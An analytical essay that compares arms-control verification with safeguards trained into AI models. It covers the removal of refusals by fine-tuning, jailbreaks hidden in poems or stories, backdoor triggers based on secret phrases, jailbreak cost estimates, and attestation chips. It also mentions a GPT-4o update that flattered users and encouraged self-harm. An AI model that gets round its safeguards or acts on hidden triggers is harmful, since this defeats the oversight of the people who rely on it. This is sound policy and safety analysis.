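Self-destruction usually depends on an electronic timer. American troops can set some scatterable mines to blow themselves up after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer fails, the mine usually still stops working when its battery runs down, because it needs electricity to explode. This backup, called self-deactivation, is impossible in a mine with a purely mechanical trigger.

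The battery is more dependable than the self-destruct mechanism. For self-destruction to work, the timer has to survive the landing and keep running, and then the detonator has to fire. The battery only has to run out, which it eventually will, though the date is less certain because temperature affects how long it lasts. If the same battery powers both the timer and the trigger and fails early, the mine cannot destroy itself, but it also cannot explode when someone steps on it.

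In 2020 the US Defense Department put the chance of an American mine still being active after its set period at six in a million, far below the one in 1,000 that the annex allows. Experience after the 1991 Gulf War was less reassuring. American forces had scattered about 118,000 self-destructing anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait had found well over a thousand that had failed to self-destruct. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would have left about 12 in the whole war zone.

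These figures are more consistent than they seem. Some of the mines in Kuwait may never have armed, and most of the others probably had dead batteries by the time anyone found them. The 90 per cent rule would have allowed several times as many leftover mines. But deminers in the sector could not tell a dead mine from a live one by sight, so they had to treat every one as live.

This was one of the main objections from campaigners who wanted a complete ban. A field of 1,000 mines that just meets the rule may still contain 99 dead mines and one live one, and a farmer cannot safely use the land until someone has removed all 100. The army that scattered the mines may have left by then, and the protocol makes the government that controls the territory responsible for clearing them, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office.

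Campaigners also pointed out that a self-destructing mine is as likely as any other mine to injure a child until its timer runs out. Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of them in minutes, and records of where they landed may be poor. Many governments thought an exemption would favour rich countries, which could afford such mines and would keep them while asking poorer countries to give up simple ones.

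Supporters of self-destructing mines answered that nearly all the harm mines do to civilians after a war comes from mines that stay active. They were right, but campaigners were comparing self-destructing mines with no mines at all. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines makes no exception for mines that switch themselves off. The United States had sought an exemption for some of its own mines and did not join.

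The protocol does not provide for inspectors to test mines, so other countries have to rely on the maker until the mines are used and deminers can see how many failed. States could also postpone compliance for their existing mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in 1998. Belarus did so, according to the declarations in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

Even so, a timer has an advantage over a ban, because leaving a treaty does not lengthen the timer in a mine already on the ground. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began leaving the 1997 ban treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia, and each needed to give only six months' notice. A government with timed mines that wanted longer-lasting ones would have to buy or build them.

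### Altering bombers and submarines

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and 800 launchers, a term that covered missile silos, mobile launchers, submarine missile tubes and heavy bombers. A state could take a launcher off the count by destroying it or by converting it so that it could no longer launch nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes these conversion rules as far less demanding than those of START, its 1991 predecessor.

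Under START, states often eliminated weapons and related equipment by cutting them up. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists required the launch canister of a mobile missile to be cut into two roughly equal pieces, or into three with at least 1.5 metres cut from each end. Inspectors watched, and their team leader and an escort from the host country signed a written report. The United States chopped up hundreds of B-52 bombers with a heavy falling blade and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them.

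Under New START, the United States limited some of its newer B-52H bombers to conventional weapons. According to a Russian letter described in TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019), technicians removed the "nuclear code enabling switch" and a connection box from each aircraft. They also fitted a plate to prevent the switch from being reinstalled, removed cable connectors and capped bundles of wire. The switch was probably part of the aircraft's own coded lock, and the crew could not release the lock without the switch.

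*A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020) explains that the technicians left the attachment points for nuclear weapons in place because the bombers also use them for conventional weapons.

The navy also disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. Gas forces a Trident missile out of its tube, and the missile's engine ignites once it is clear of the water. Workers removed the gas generators from the disabled tubes and fixed a steel cover over each one.

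By the end of 2015, Russian inspectors had seen the first converted B-52H. They also examined the tubes on one submarine, the USS West Virginia. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and by early 2018 the two countries had together carried out 252, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Russia's complaint

Both countries had to meet the treaty's limits by 5 February 2018, and the United States reported 800 launchers, exactly the limit. Russia objected that the Americans had reached that number partly by leaving out 41 B-52H bombers and 56 Trident tubes. Russia said it could not confirm that these were incapable of using nuclear weapons. If all 97 had counted, the American total would have been 897, about 12 per cent over the limit. Russia also wanted the United States to count four silos that the air force used for training.

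Russia objected to the tubes partly because of their steel covers. Russian officials argued that workers could easily remove a cover and that, while it was on, inspectors could not see whether the tube could hold a missile. The United States said it had removed parts from inside the tubes, but Vaddi and Acton report that it was unwilling to let inspectors confirm this.

The difficulty with the bombers was that Russia had seen one converted aircraft and had to take the other 40 largely on trust. Spot checks could have helped. Suppose the United States secretly restored ten of the 40 and inspectors chose five at random. The chance that all five would be properly converted is

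(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.22

so the inspectors would catch the deception nearly four times in five. This works only if they can recognise a restored bomber when they see one, and Russia said they could not.

The United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be permanent, and that for as long as the treaty lasted, Russia could use inspections to check that the alterations were still in place. It also offered Russia a cabinet-level written declaration that it did not intend to restore the bombers, and a closer look at the steel covers. Russia called the offers "a step in the right direction" but said they were not enough.

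The Americans had a good case based on the treaty's wording. The protocol let each state choose among several methods of conversion, including removing the gas generators. But it also required that the other side be able to confirm the result, and a state cannot confirm that a part is missing if it is not allowed to look. Vaddi and Acton conclude that the United States acted in good faith but would probably have made the same complaint in Russia's position.

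Russia also had reason to press the matter, because a dispute over American conversions gave it something to bargain with. The 2018 letter answered American questions about several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile, which Russia said the treaty did not cover.

Russia had accepted other American conversions. The US Navy had earlier converted four ballistic missile submarines to carry cruise missiles by making their tubes shorter and narrower, so a Trident missile no longer fit. An inspector could confirm this by looking inside the tubes. Russia also accepted that the B-1B was no longer a nuclear bomber, partly because the United States had converted the whole fleet and kept it at separate bases.

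Russia proposed a similar arrangement for the B-52H, in which the converted aircraft would move to bases without equipment for handling nuclear weapons. The United States refused because the treaty did not require this. Vaddi and Acton think that by proposing it, Russia tacitly admitted that no alteration to the aircraft would have satisfied it.

### How hard the limits are to undo

These alterations vary mainly in how long they take to reverse and whether the other country would notice.

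| Alteration | What it takes to undo | Chance that the other country notices |
|---|---|---|
| Missile canister cut into pieces | A new canister | Good, if it watches the factories |
| Tubes made shorter and narrower | Major work in a shipyard | Good, because the submarine is out of service for a long time |
| Tubes with a steel cover and no gas generator | Removing the cover and refitting the parts | Poor without inspections, because the work could be part of routine maintenance |
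| B-52H without its nuclear switch and wiring | Refitting the parts | Fair if technicians also put back the external antennas, poor if they do not |

A limit that nobody can undo is the most reassuring. The cut-up canister will never hold a missile again, whatever happens to relations between the two countries. But a state with a missile factory can build another canister, so even START needed rules and inspections to track new production.

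A limit that takes months of visible work to undo can also support a promise. If the United States had started to rebuild the tubes on its cruise missile submarines, Russia could have seen the submarines in dock and had time to protest or prepare. A limit can be reversible as long as someone is watching and the work to undo it takes longer than the other country needs to discover it and respond.

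The covered tubes and the B-52Hs offered much less warning. The American air force estimated in 2024 that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 of the bombers would cost $4.5 million, or about $150,000 each, a small sum for a heavy bomber (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). An official in the B-52 programme called the work "relatively easy".

Albon's count of 30 converted bombers is lower than Russia's count of 41, probably because Russia included aircraft in storage. The United States kept 46 nuclear B-52Hs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*. Adding Russia's count of 41 converted B-52Hs gives 87, but the air force flies only 76.

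The air force expected to finish the whole group by 2029, three years after the treaty ended. The schedule was long because it planned to do the work during maintenance scheduled up to two years ahead, not because each bomber needed years of work. In an emergency, the first few could probably be ready much sooner. Outsiders might notice the change, because nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a distinctive antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, but a state that wanted to hide it would have a reason to leave the antennas off.

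How much a secret reversal would matter depends on what other weapons the state has. Refilling the 56 converted tubes with missiles carrying four or five warheads each would have added roughly 220 to 280 warheads to an allowance of 1,550. That would have been a serious breach, but the United States could already destroy Russia's cities with the weapons the treaty allowed. Because the conversions limited the number of weapons but left the United States able to attack, they are better evidence about whether one state can check another's alterations than about whether a state would keep a limit that stopped it from doing something it badly wanted to do.

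### After inspections ended

The United States had argued that Russia could keep checking the conversions, but inspections stopped well before the treaty ended. The two countries suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits.

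After Russia stopped supplying the data that New START required, the United States responded by withholding its own updated figures in March 2023 and notices about individual missiles and launchers from that June, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). No one has reported changes to the converted bombers or launch tubes, but Russia had lost its main means of detecting any. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Russian inspectors had not seen a converted launcher for almost six years.

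Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the numerical limits for at least another year. President Trump rejected an extension and called for a better treaty, TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026) reported. The article noted that nobody had explained how the two countries would check a voluntary limit without inspections. In the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no such deal.

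Soon afterwards, the air force said it could make its entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. In December 2024, Congress had authorised the air force to start doing this after the treaty ended, but had not required it to. The air force would not say what it was doing with its forces. It is also unclear how much work it would take to reopen the submarine tubes.

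In April, Gebara (2026), an American air force general, told Congress that no formal limits on the American and Russian arsenals remained. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries were not discussing the subject. By November they were talking, but only in general terms. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media, reports that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

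## Restrictions trained into AI models

An AI model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests, using the same process that gives the model its skills. The model contains no part like the switch that American technicians removed, or the wires they capped, when they converted a B-52. A Russian inspector could at least look at where the bomber's parts had been.

### How a model comes to refuse

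A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's billions or trillions of weights.

In the first and most expensive stage of training, called pretraining, the developer's computers take a batch of existing text and check how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. They then change the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. After a great many of these adjustments, called steps, the model can answer questions on most subjects, including dangerous ones, and has little tendency to refuse.

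Refusals come from later training. The developer collects sample requests with suitable answers, some of which are refusals. Training on these examples makes the model likely to refuse similar requests. The developer also has the model write several answers to the same request, and people or another AI model rate them. Further training, called reinforcement learning, then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that got high ratings.

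The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes one way of combining these methods. The developer trained one copy of the pretrained model for ability and used separate examples and ratings to train another to follow a set of principles. It then trained a single model to imitate both, so the final model learned its skills and restrictions together.

A simplified case shows what this training changes. Suppose a model can respond to a request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and gives each a score. If d is the refusal's score minus the other score, then

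chance of refusing = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

where e is about 2.718. Before safety training d might be −2, and the model would refuse 12 per cent of the time. If training raises d to 5, it refuses 99.3 per cent of the time. Further training with the opposite examples lowers d again, and nothing in the formula makes that direction harder.

A model's chance of refusing also never reaches 100 per cent. If it refuses 99.3 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a person who asks 100 times has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. A nuclear lock can stop accepting codes after a few wrong tries, but a model running on the user's own computer has no such limit.

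### The holder is also a keyholder

Anyone who has a model's weights and some computing power can remove a trained refusal by fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights automatically from examples, just as the developer's own training did. The weights that produce the refusal also produce everything else the model does, so no one can delete the refusal as they could the speed check in a satellite navigation receiver, but the holder does not need to find it to change it. Fine-tuning requires no secret code that the developer could withhold, and the model has no tamper response. If an attempt damages the model, the holder can start again from a saved copy.

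*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over the abilities a model already has. Those abilities remain, and a little more training can bring them back. On this view, a model trained to refuse questions about viruses still has the information needed to answer them.

A user can sometimes get past a refusal without changing the weights, by wording the request so that the model does not treat it as forbidden. This is called a jailbreak. The security company F5 (2026) describes attacks that put a harmful request in a poem or a story, and doubts that a filter for particular wordings could catch them all. An adversary can supply the information this limit depends on, just as one can send false position signals to a drone.

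### What removing a refusal costs

Researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. It reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models, whose weights anyone can download, specifically to disable safeguards.

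Removing these restrictions costs much less than training the model. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, fine-tuning could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps, and often fewer. In that study's tests, a step used about 30,000 tokens, so 300 steps would use about 9 million. Training the study's models took 550 billion tokens, about 60,000 times as many. Computing cost for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the same ratio held for a model that cost $100 million to train, removing its refusals would cost less than $2,000 in computing. This is a rough estimate, because the amount of fine-tuning needed varies with the model and the method.

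Owners can also remove refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may weaken the safeguards.

A developer can release an open-weight model with a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, but users can leave the filter out. The developer also can't recall the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. According to Casper and colleagues, people were later downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

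### Training against a simulated attacker

In 2024, researchers tried to build something closer to the nuclear weapon's tamper response. In the best-known method, TAR, the developer's computers repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model to bring back a forbidden ability. They then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have worked less well, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary skills. In effect, the training aims to raise

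ordinary ability − (k × forbidden ability after the simulated attack)

where k sets how much the developer is willing to give up for protection. The forbidden ability that matters here is the one the attacker ends up with, whereas ordinary safety training considers only how the finished model behaves.

The protection held against some attacks and failed against others. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR because it was expensive and delicate. Two later assessments they cite found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and that the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. A real attacker can choose a method that the developer did not simulate, and can keep trying on copies of the model.

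Newer defences have not clearly solved the problem. The finding of a May 2026 assessment is in its title, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Results are also hard to compare because researchers have tested defences in such different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

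These tests are still far better evidence than anything public about nuclear locks, because anyone can download a model and try to break its protections.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* tested a different approach, keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learned it. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. As a stand-in for dangerous material, they chose biology related to biological weapons but harmless enough to study openly.

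The researchers set aside any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. In the strictest version, they discarded all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, they used a small AI model to review some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The standard multiple-choice test was an unreliable measure of what the models had learned, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare them. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on that version, but on general tests they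 did as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened one of these later protections but did not affect the filtered models, because the text contained none of the biology they lacked.

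The 305 million tokens of fine-tuning were the most in any comparable study, but they would not be much for a well-funded adversary. They amount to about 0.06 per cent of the original training. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. The experiment did not establish how much more the models could withstand. However, the holder of a filtered model must also find and assemble the missing material, which may be harder than paying for the computing.

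Filtering also failed when the information came from outside the model. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could answer correctly. A model with a web search tool could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking, which trains the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, did better on this test. Combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no defence resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

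The researchers also tried using invented documents to teach a model false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not help, and it often raised the model's score on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### What researchers tried next

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text along with a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. This preserved more useful knowledge for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge, and it worked better in larger models. That is encouraging because the most dangerous models are likely to be much larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

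Filtering has also worked outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 million to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made most of these models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. However, these models are small compared with leading language models, so a group that can't restore the missing ability might be able to train its own model.

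*DETER* (2026) explores whether developers get better results from using the dangerous material than from discarding it. At intervals during pretraining, the method adjusts the weights to suppress knowledge of the chosen subject. The aim is a model that doesn't know the subject and is slower to learn it than a model that has never seen the material.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering out the training data for a whole field of science can give lasting protection, but that filtering does not do the same for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate closely connected skills, such as attacking and defending computer networks.

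The same difficulty applies to State A's promise not to attack State B. State A could leave virology out of a military model, but the knowledge needed to attack State B is mostly the same as the knowledge needed to attack anyone else or to plan a defence. State A would have to rely on training the model to refuse, and a trained refusal is easier to remove than a gap in the model's knowledge.

Developers filter their training data but often say little about how. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing personal information and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, so results from a careful experiment may not carry over to a commercial model.

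### OpenAI retrains its own model

OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, so before releasing the model, it tried to find out how dangerous the model would be without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on competition problems that require breaking into practice systems.

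Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both subjects. OpenAI also tested whether the release would greatly improve the biological abilities available in open-weight models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). On most evaluations, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well, and OpenAI published the weights.

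This is a more realistic safety test than counting refusals, because it does not depend on the refusals surviving. OpenAI also had the skills and computing power to mount a serious attack. But it was judging its own product against its own threshold, and had a commercial interest in a favourable result.

The second test also becomes less reassuring if every developer uses it. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, but several such releases could add up to a large increase. The results apply only to the tools available in August 2025. OpenAI cannot recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss, so someone who downloaded it then can combine it with better search tools or training methods today.

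### Limits on the developer's own servers

Users of a hosted model send requests and receive answers but do not have the weights. The developer can therefore add limits that users cannot tamper with, much as SpaceX can enforce a speed limit through its satellite network.

One limit is a classifier, a separate program that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous and can block it. Some classifiers read the text, and others examine the model's internal calculations as it works. The developer can also check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and close accounts. If someone finds a way around a classifier, the developer can fix it for every user at once.

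Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly blocking 0.5 per cent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting would catch more of the remaining five but block more legitimate requests, including some from biologists and security engineers.

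These layers work much better at some companies than at others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a leading hosted model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

| Model | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found below $14,000 |
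| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Under $300, and $24 in its weakest subject |

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit because FAR.AI stopped without finding a working jailbreak. That cost would deter a hobbyist, but not a well-funded criminal group or a state. Because an attacker can choose among the models, the two that are cheaper to jailbreak weaken the protection that the other two provide.

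Whoever can set the limits on a hosted model can also withdraw it. According to F5, the US Commerce Department suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 because of a jailbreak. The government had lifted the suspension by mid-July. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 that summer and said it was working with the government on a repeatable process for future models.

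By November, Anthropic no longer considered its filters good enough for its next release. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them.

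The release pause appears to be a separate decision from the six-week delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model, though Johnson's article treats them as one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay's main purposes were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developer intends. Securing the weights matters because anyone who stole them would bypass the filters, account checks and monitoring, and would only have to remove the trained refusals.

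Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, and researchers have used these services to weaken refusals. The developer can inspect the training examples and the resulting model, which it could not do if the customer had a copy of the weights, but it has to know what to look for.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests a way to combine hosting with filtered training data. The developer would leave sensitive knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database and connect the two only for trusted users. A stolen copy of the weights would then lack that knowledge, though the thief could still find the text elsewhere and supply it to the model.

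None of these layers restrains the developer itself, or a government that runs its own military model.

### Waiting for an open-weight substitute

Someone blocked by a hosted model can wait for an equally capable open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that in December 2026 the wait was about three months for general ability. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on a common set of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it.

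The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Others have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research group, compares overall ability using its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the British government's AI Security Institute looked only at skills useful for hacking and computer security.

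| Source | What it compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

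The lag in cyber skills is probably the better guide to how long a filter on hacking requests stays useful. That lag may be shrinking, since the AI Security Institute had measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. All these figures leave out unreleased models, so the gap between open-weight models and the best private ones is probably longer.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a substitute can appear. By Raschka's figures, the model came out in early June, days before the US government cut off access. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5's overall score by 4 November, and Ergo had matched it by 1 December. Anyone could download either model, and no government could suspend the downloaded copies. The scores measure general ability, so neither model was necessarily as good at whatever had worried the government in June.

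Someone who has the weights of a large model also needs the hardware to run it. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, far more than a home computer has. A hobbyist would have to rent a server or use a smaller, weaker model. The cost is minor for a company, a state or a well-funded criminal group.

A developer that keeps its weights secret and its filters strong can therefore delay misuse by several months, as long as no rival with weaker filters offers an equally capable model. Defenders can use that time, for example, to fix software flaws that the new model can find. An open-weight developer would have to postpone its own release to preserve this delay, and the leading open-weight developers are spread across competing countries.

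## Could a trained restriction serve as one state's promise to another?

The argument that State B can rely on State A's promise not to attack it with military AI has four steps. Training makes the model refuse to carry out such attacks, B can check that it does, A cannot secretly undo the training, and B is therefore safer than if it had only A's word.

### Would the model refuse?

Training can make a model refuse nearly every request that plainly describes an attack on B, but it is harder to train a model to refuse harmful requests that never mention B. A's officers could ask the model to find flaws in a certain make of power-station controller without adding that B's power stations use it. They could also split an attack into twenty jobs that each look like routine defence work. A model that refused all such jobs would be of little use for protecting A's own power stations.

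A would probably want an exception for self-defence, because few governments would give up the right to strike back. But the exception would apply only if B attacked first, and the model would have only A's account of that. If A had decided to attack B, it could show the model false reports of an attack by B. Without the exception, the refusal would be simpler to test, but A would have a strong reason to remove the refusal in the first hours of a war.

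### What B could check

B's experts could test the model by sending it attack requests. If they sent 3,000 and the model refused them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind.

This test would not catch deliberate cheating. A could train the model to refuse unless a request contained a secret phrase. If the phrase were six words from a list of 10,000, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 30 billion years. Researchers have built models with such triggers, and nobody has a reliable way to find a well-hidden one, even with access to the weights.

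American officials have raised the same worry about a model they bought. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic's Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it for use, so it had a better chance of finding a backdoor than B would.

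A also has good reasons to keep B away from the model. Anyone who can send it thousands of requests will learn what it can do and how to confuse it, and anyone who gets the weights can run and retrain it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that might let outside auditors run a wide range of tests without seeing the weights. That would protect A's weights from theft, though B would still learn something about A's military abilities from the model's answers.

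Even a perfect test would cover only the copy that B examined, and A could put a different one into service the next day.

### Warning time

State A made the model, holds it and can lift the restriction, so it can cheaply retrain a copy to remove the restriction while the restricted model stays in service. It might also keep a second model that never had the restriction.

B's protection therefore depends on how much notice it would get:

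warning time = time A needs to undo the limit − time B needs to notice

If state A needs 12 months to undo the limit and state B would notice the work after three, B has nine months of warning. If A needs only a few days and B still takes three months to notice, B finds out about 12 weeks after the limit is gone. Rebuilding the narrowed missile tubes on America's converted submarines would have been closer to the first case, while retraining a model is much closer to the second.

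The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly plans its nuclear inspections around how quickly a state could turn missing material into a bomb. It aims to detect missing low-enriched uranium within a year but missing separated plutonium, which a state could use much sooner, within a month.

B could not expect to detect the retraining from outside. The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would have used about 24 kilowatt-hours (kWh) if each chip drew 700 watts. A model with a trillion weights is about 145 times larger than the study's models, but removing its refusals might take only 300 steps. If the energy rises in proportion to both, the retraining would use roughly 100 kWh. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day, which is 100 kWh every 40 minutes. Satellites that look for the heat of undeclared data centres would not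 detect the retraining. B would have to rely on inspectors, spies or a leak, or it would find out only when the attack came.

The warning also has to be long enough for B to respond. In the bargain that *Law-Following AI 3* describes, B gives up its own military AI in return for A's assurance. If B would need two years to rebuild its programme, nine months of warning would leave it exposed for 15 months, and it could end up worse off than if it had never accepted the promise.

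### Chips that report what they run

Remote attestation can improve B's warning time by helping it notice changes sooner. A chip sends B a cryptographic proof of what software or model it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip, and before a job starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software and weights it has loaded. B sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the hash and the number together, which prevents A from reusing an old answer. B checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the model it tested, so it can tell whether A has changed the weights.

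Attestation could cut the time B needs to notice a change from months to minutes, but it would not slow A down. A could retrain a copy of the model on computers outside the scheme and then load it. B would see the new hash at about the moment A could start using the retrained model, so B's warning time would improve only from minus 12 weeks to roughly zero.

Computers outside the scheme are the biggest gap. A model with a trillion weights would fit on 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. O'Gara and colleagues note that leading developers typically train with more than 100,000 such chips. A could run one copy of the retrained model with about 1/8,000 as many chips, though a large campaign would need many more.

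B must also trust whoever put the keys in the chips. According to O’Gara and colleagues, a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips, mostly in countries allied with the United States. If A were the United States, American companies would be vouching for their own government. If A made its own chips, it could keep copies of the keys and sign whatever it liked.

The technology is partly available. O'Gara and colleagues think some of these functions may need only new firmware or drivers, because chips already have features that check their start-up software and isolate sensitive calculations. But those features would have to withstand a state that owns the chip, and the researchers list protection against such well-resourced attackers as an open problem.

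A location check would help B find out whether A had moved declared chips to a secret site. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem nearer, unless someone has extracted the chip's key and put it in a computer close to the server. The check does not show which model the chip is running.

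### Chips that need permission

An operating licence could make the limit slower to undo. The chip works only while it has a valid licence, a message signed by whoever controls the scheme. Each licence might allow a certain number of operations, after which the chip needs a new licence. Some machine tool makers could use expiring codes that work in much the same way.

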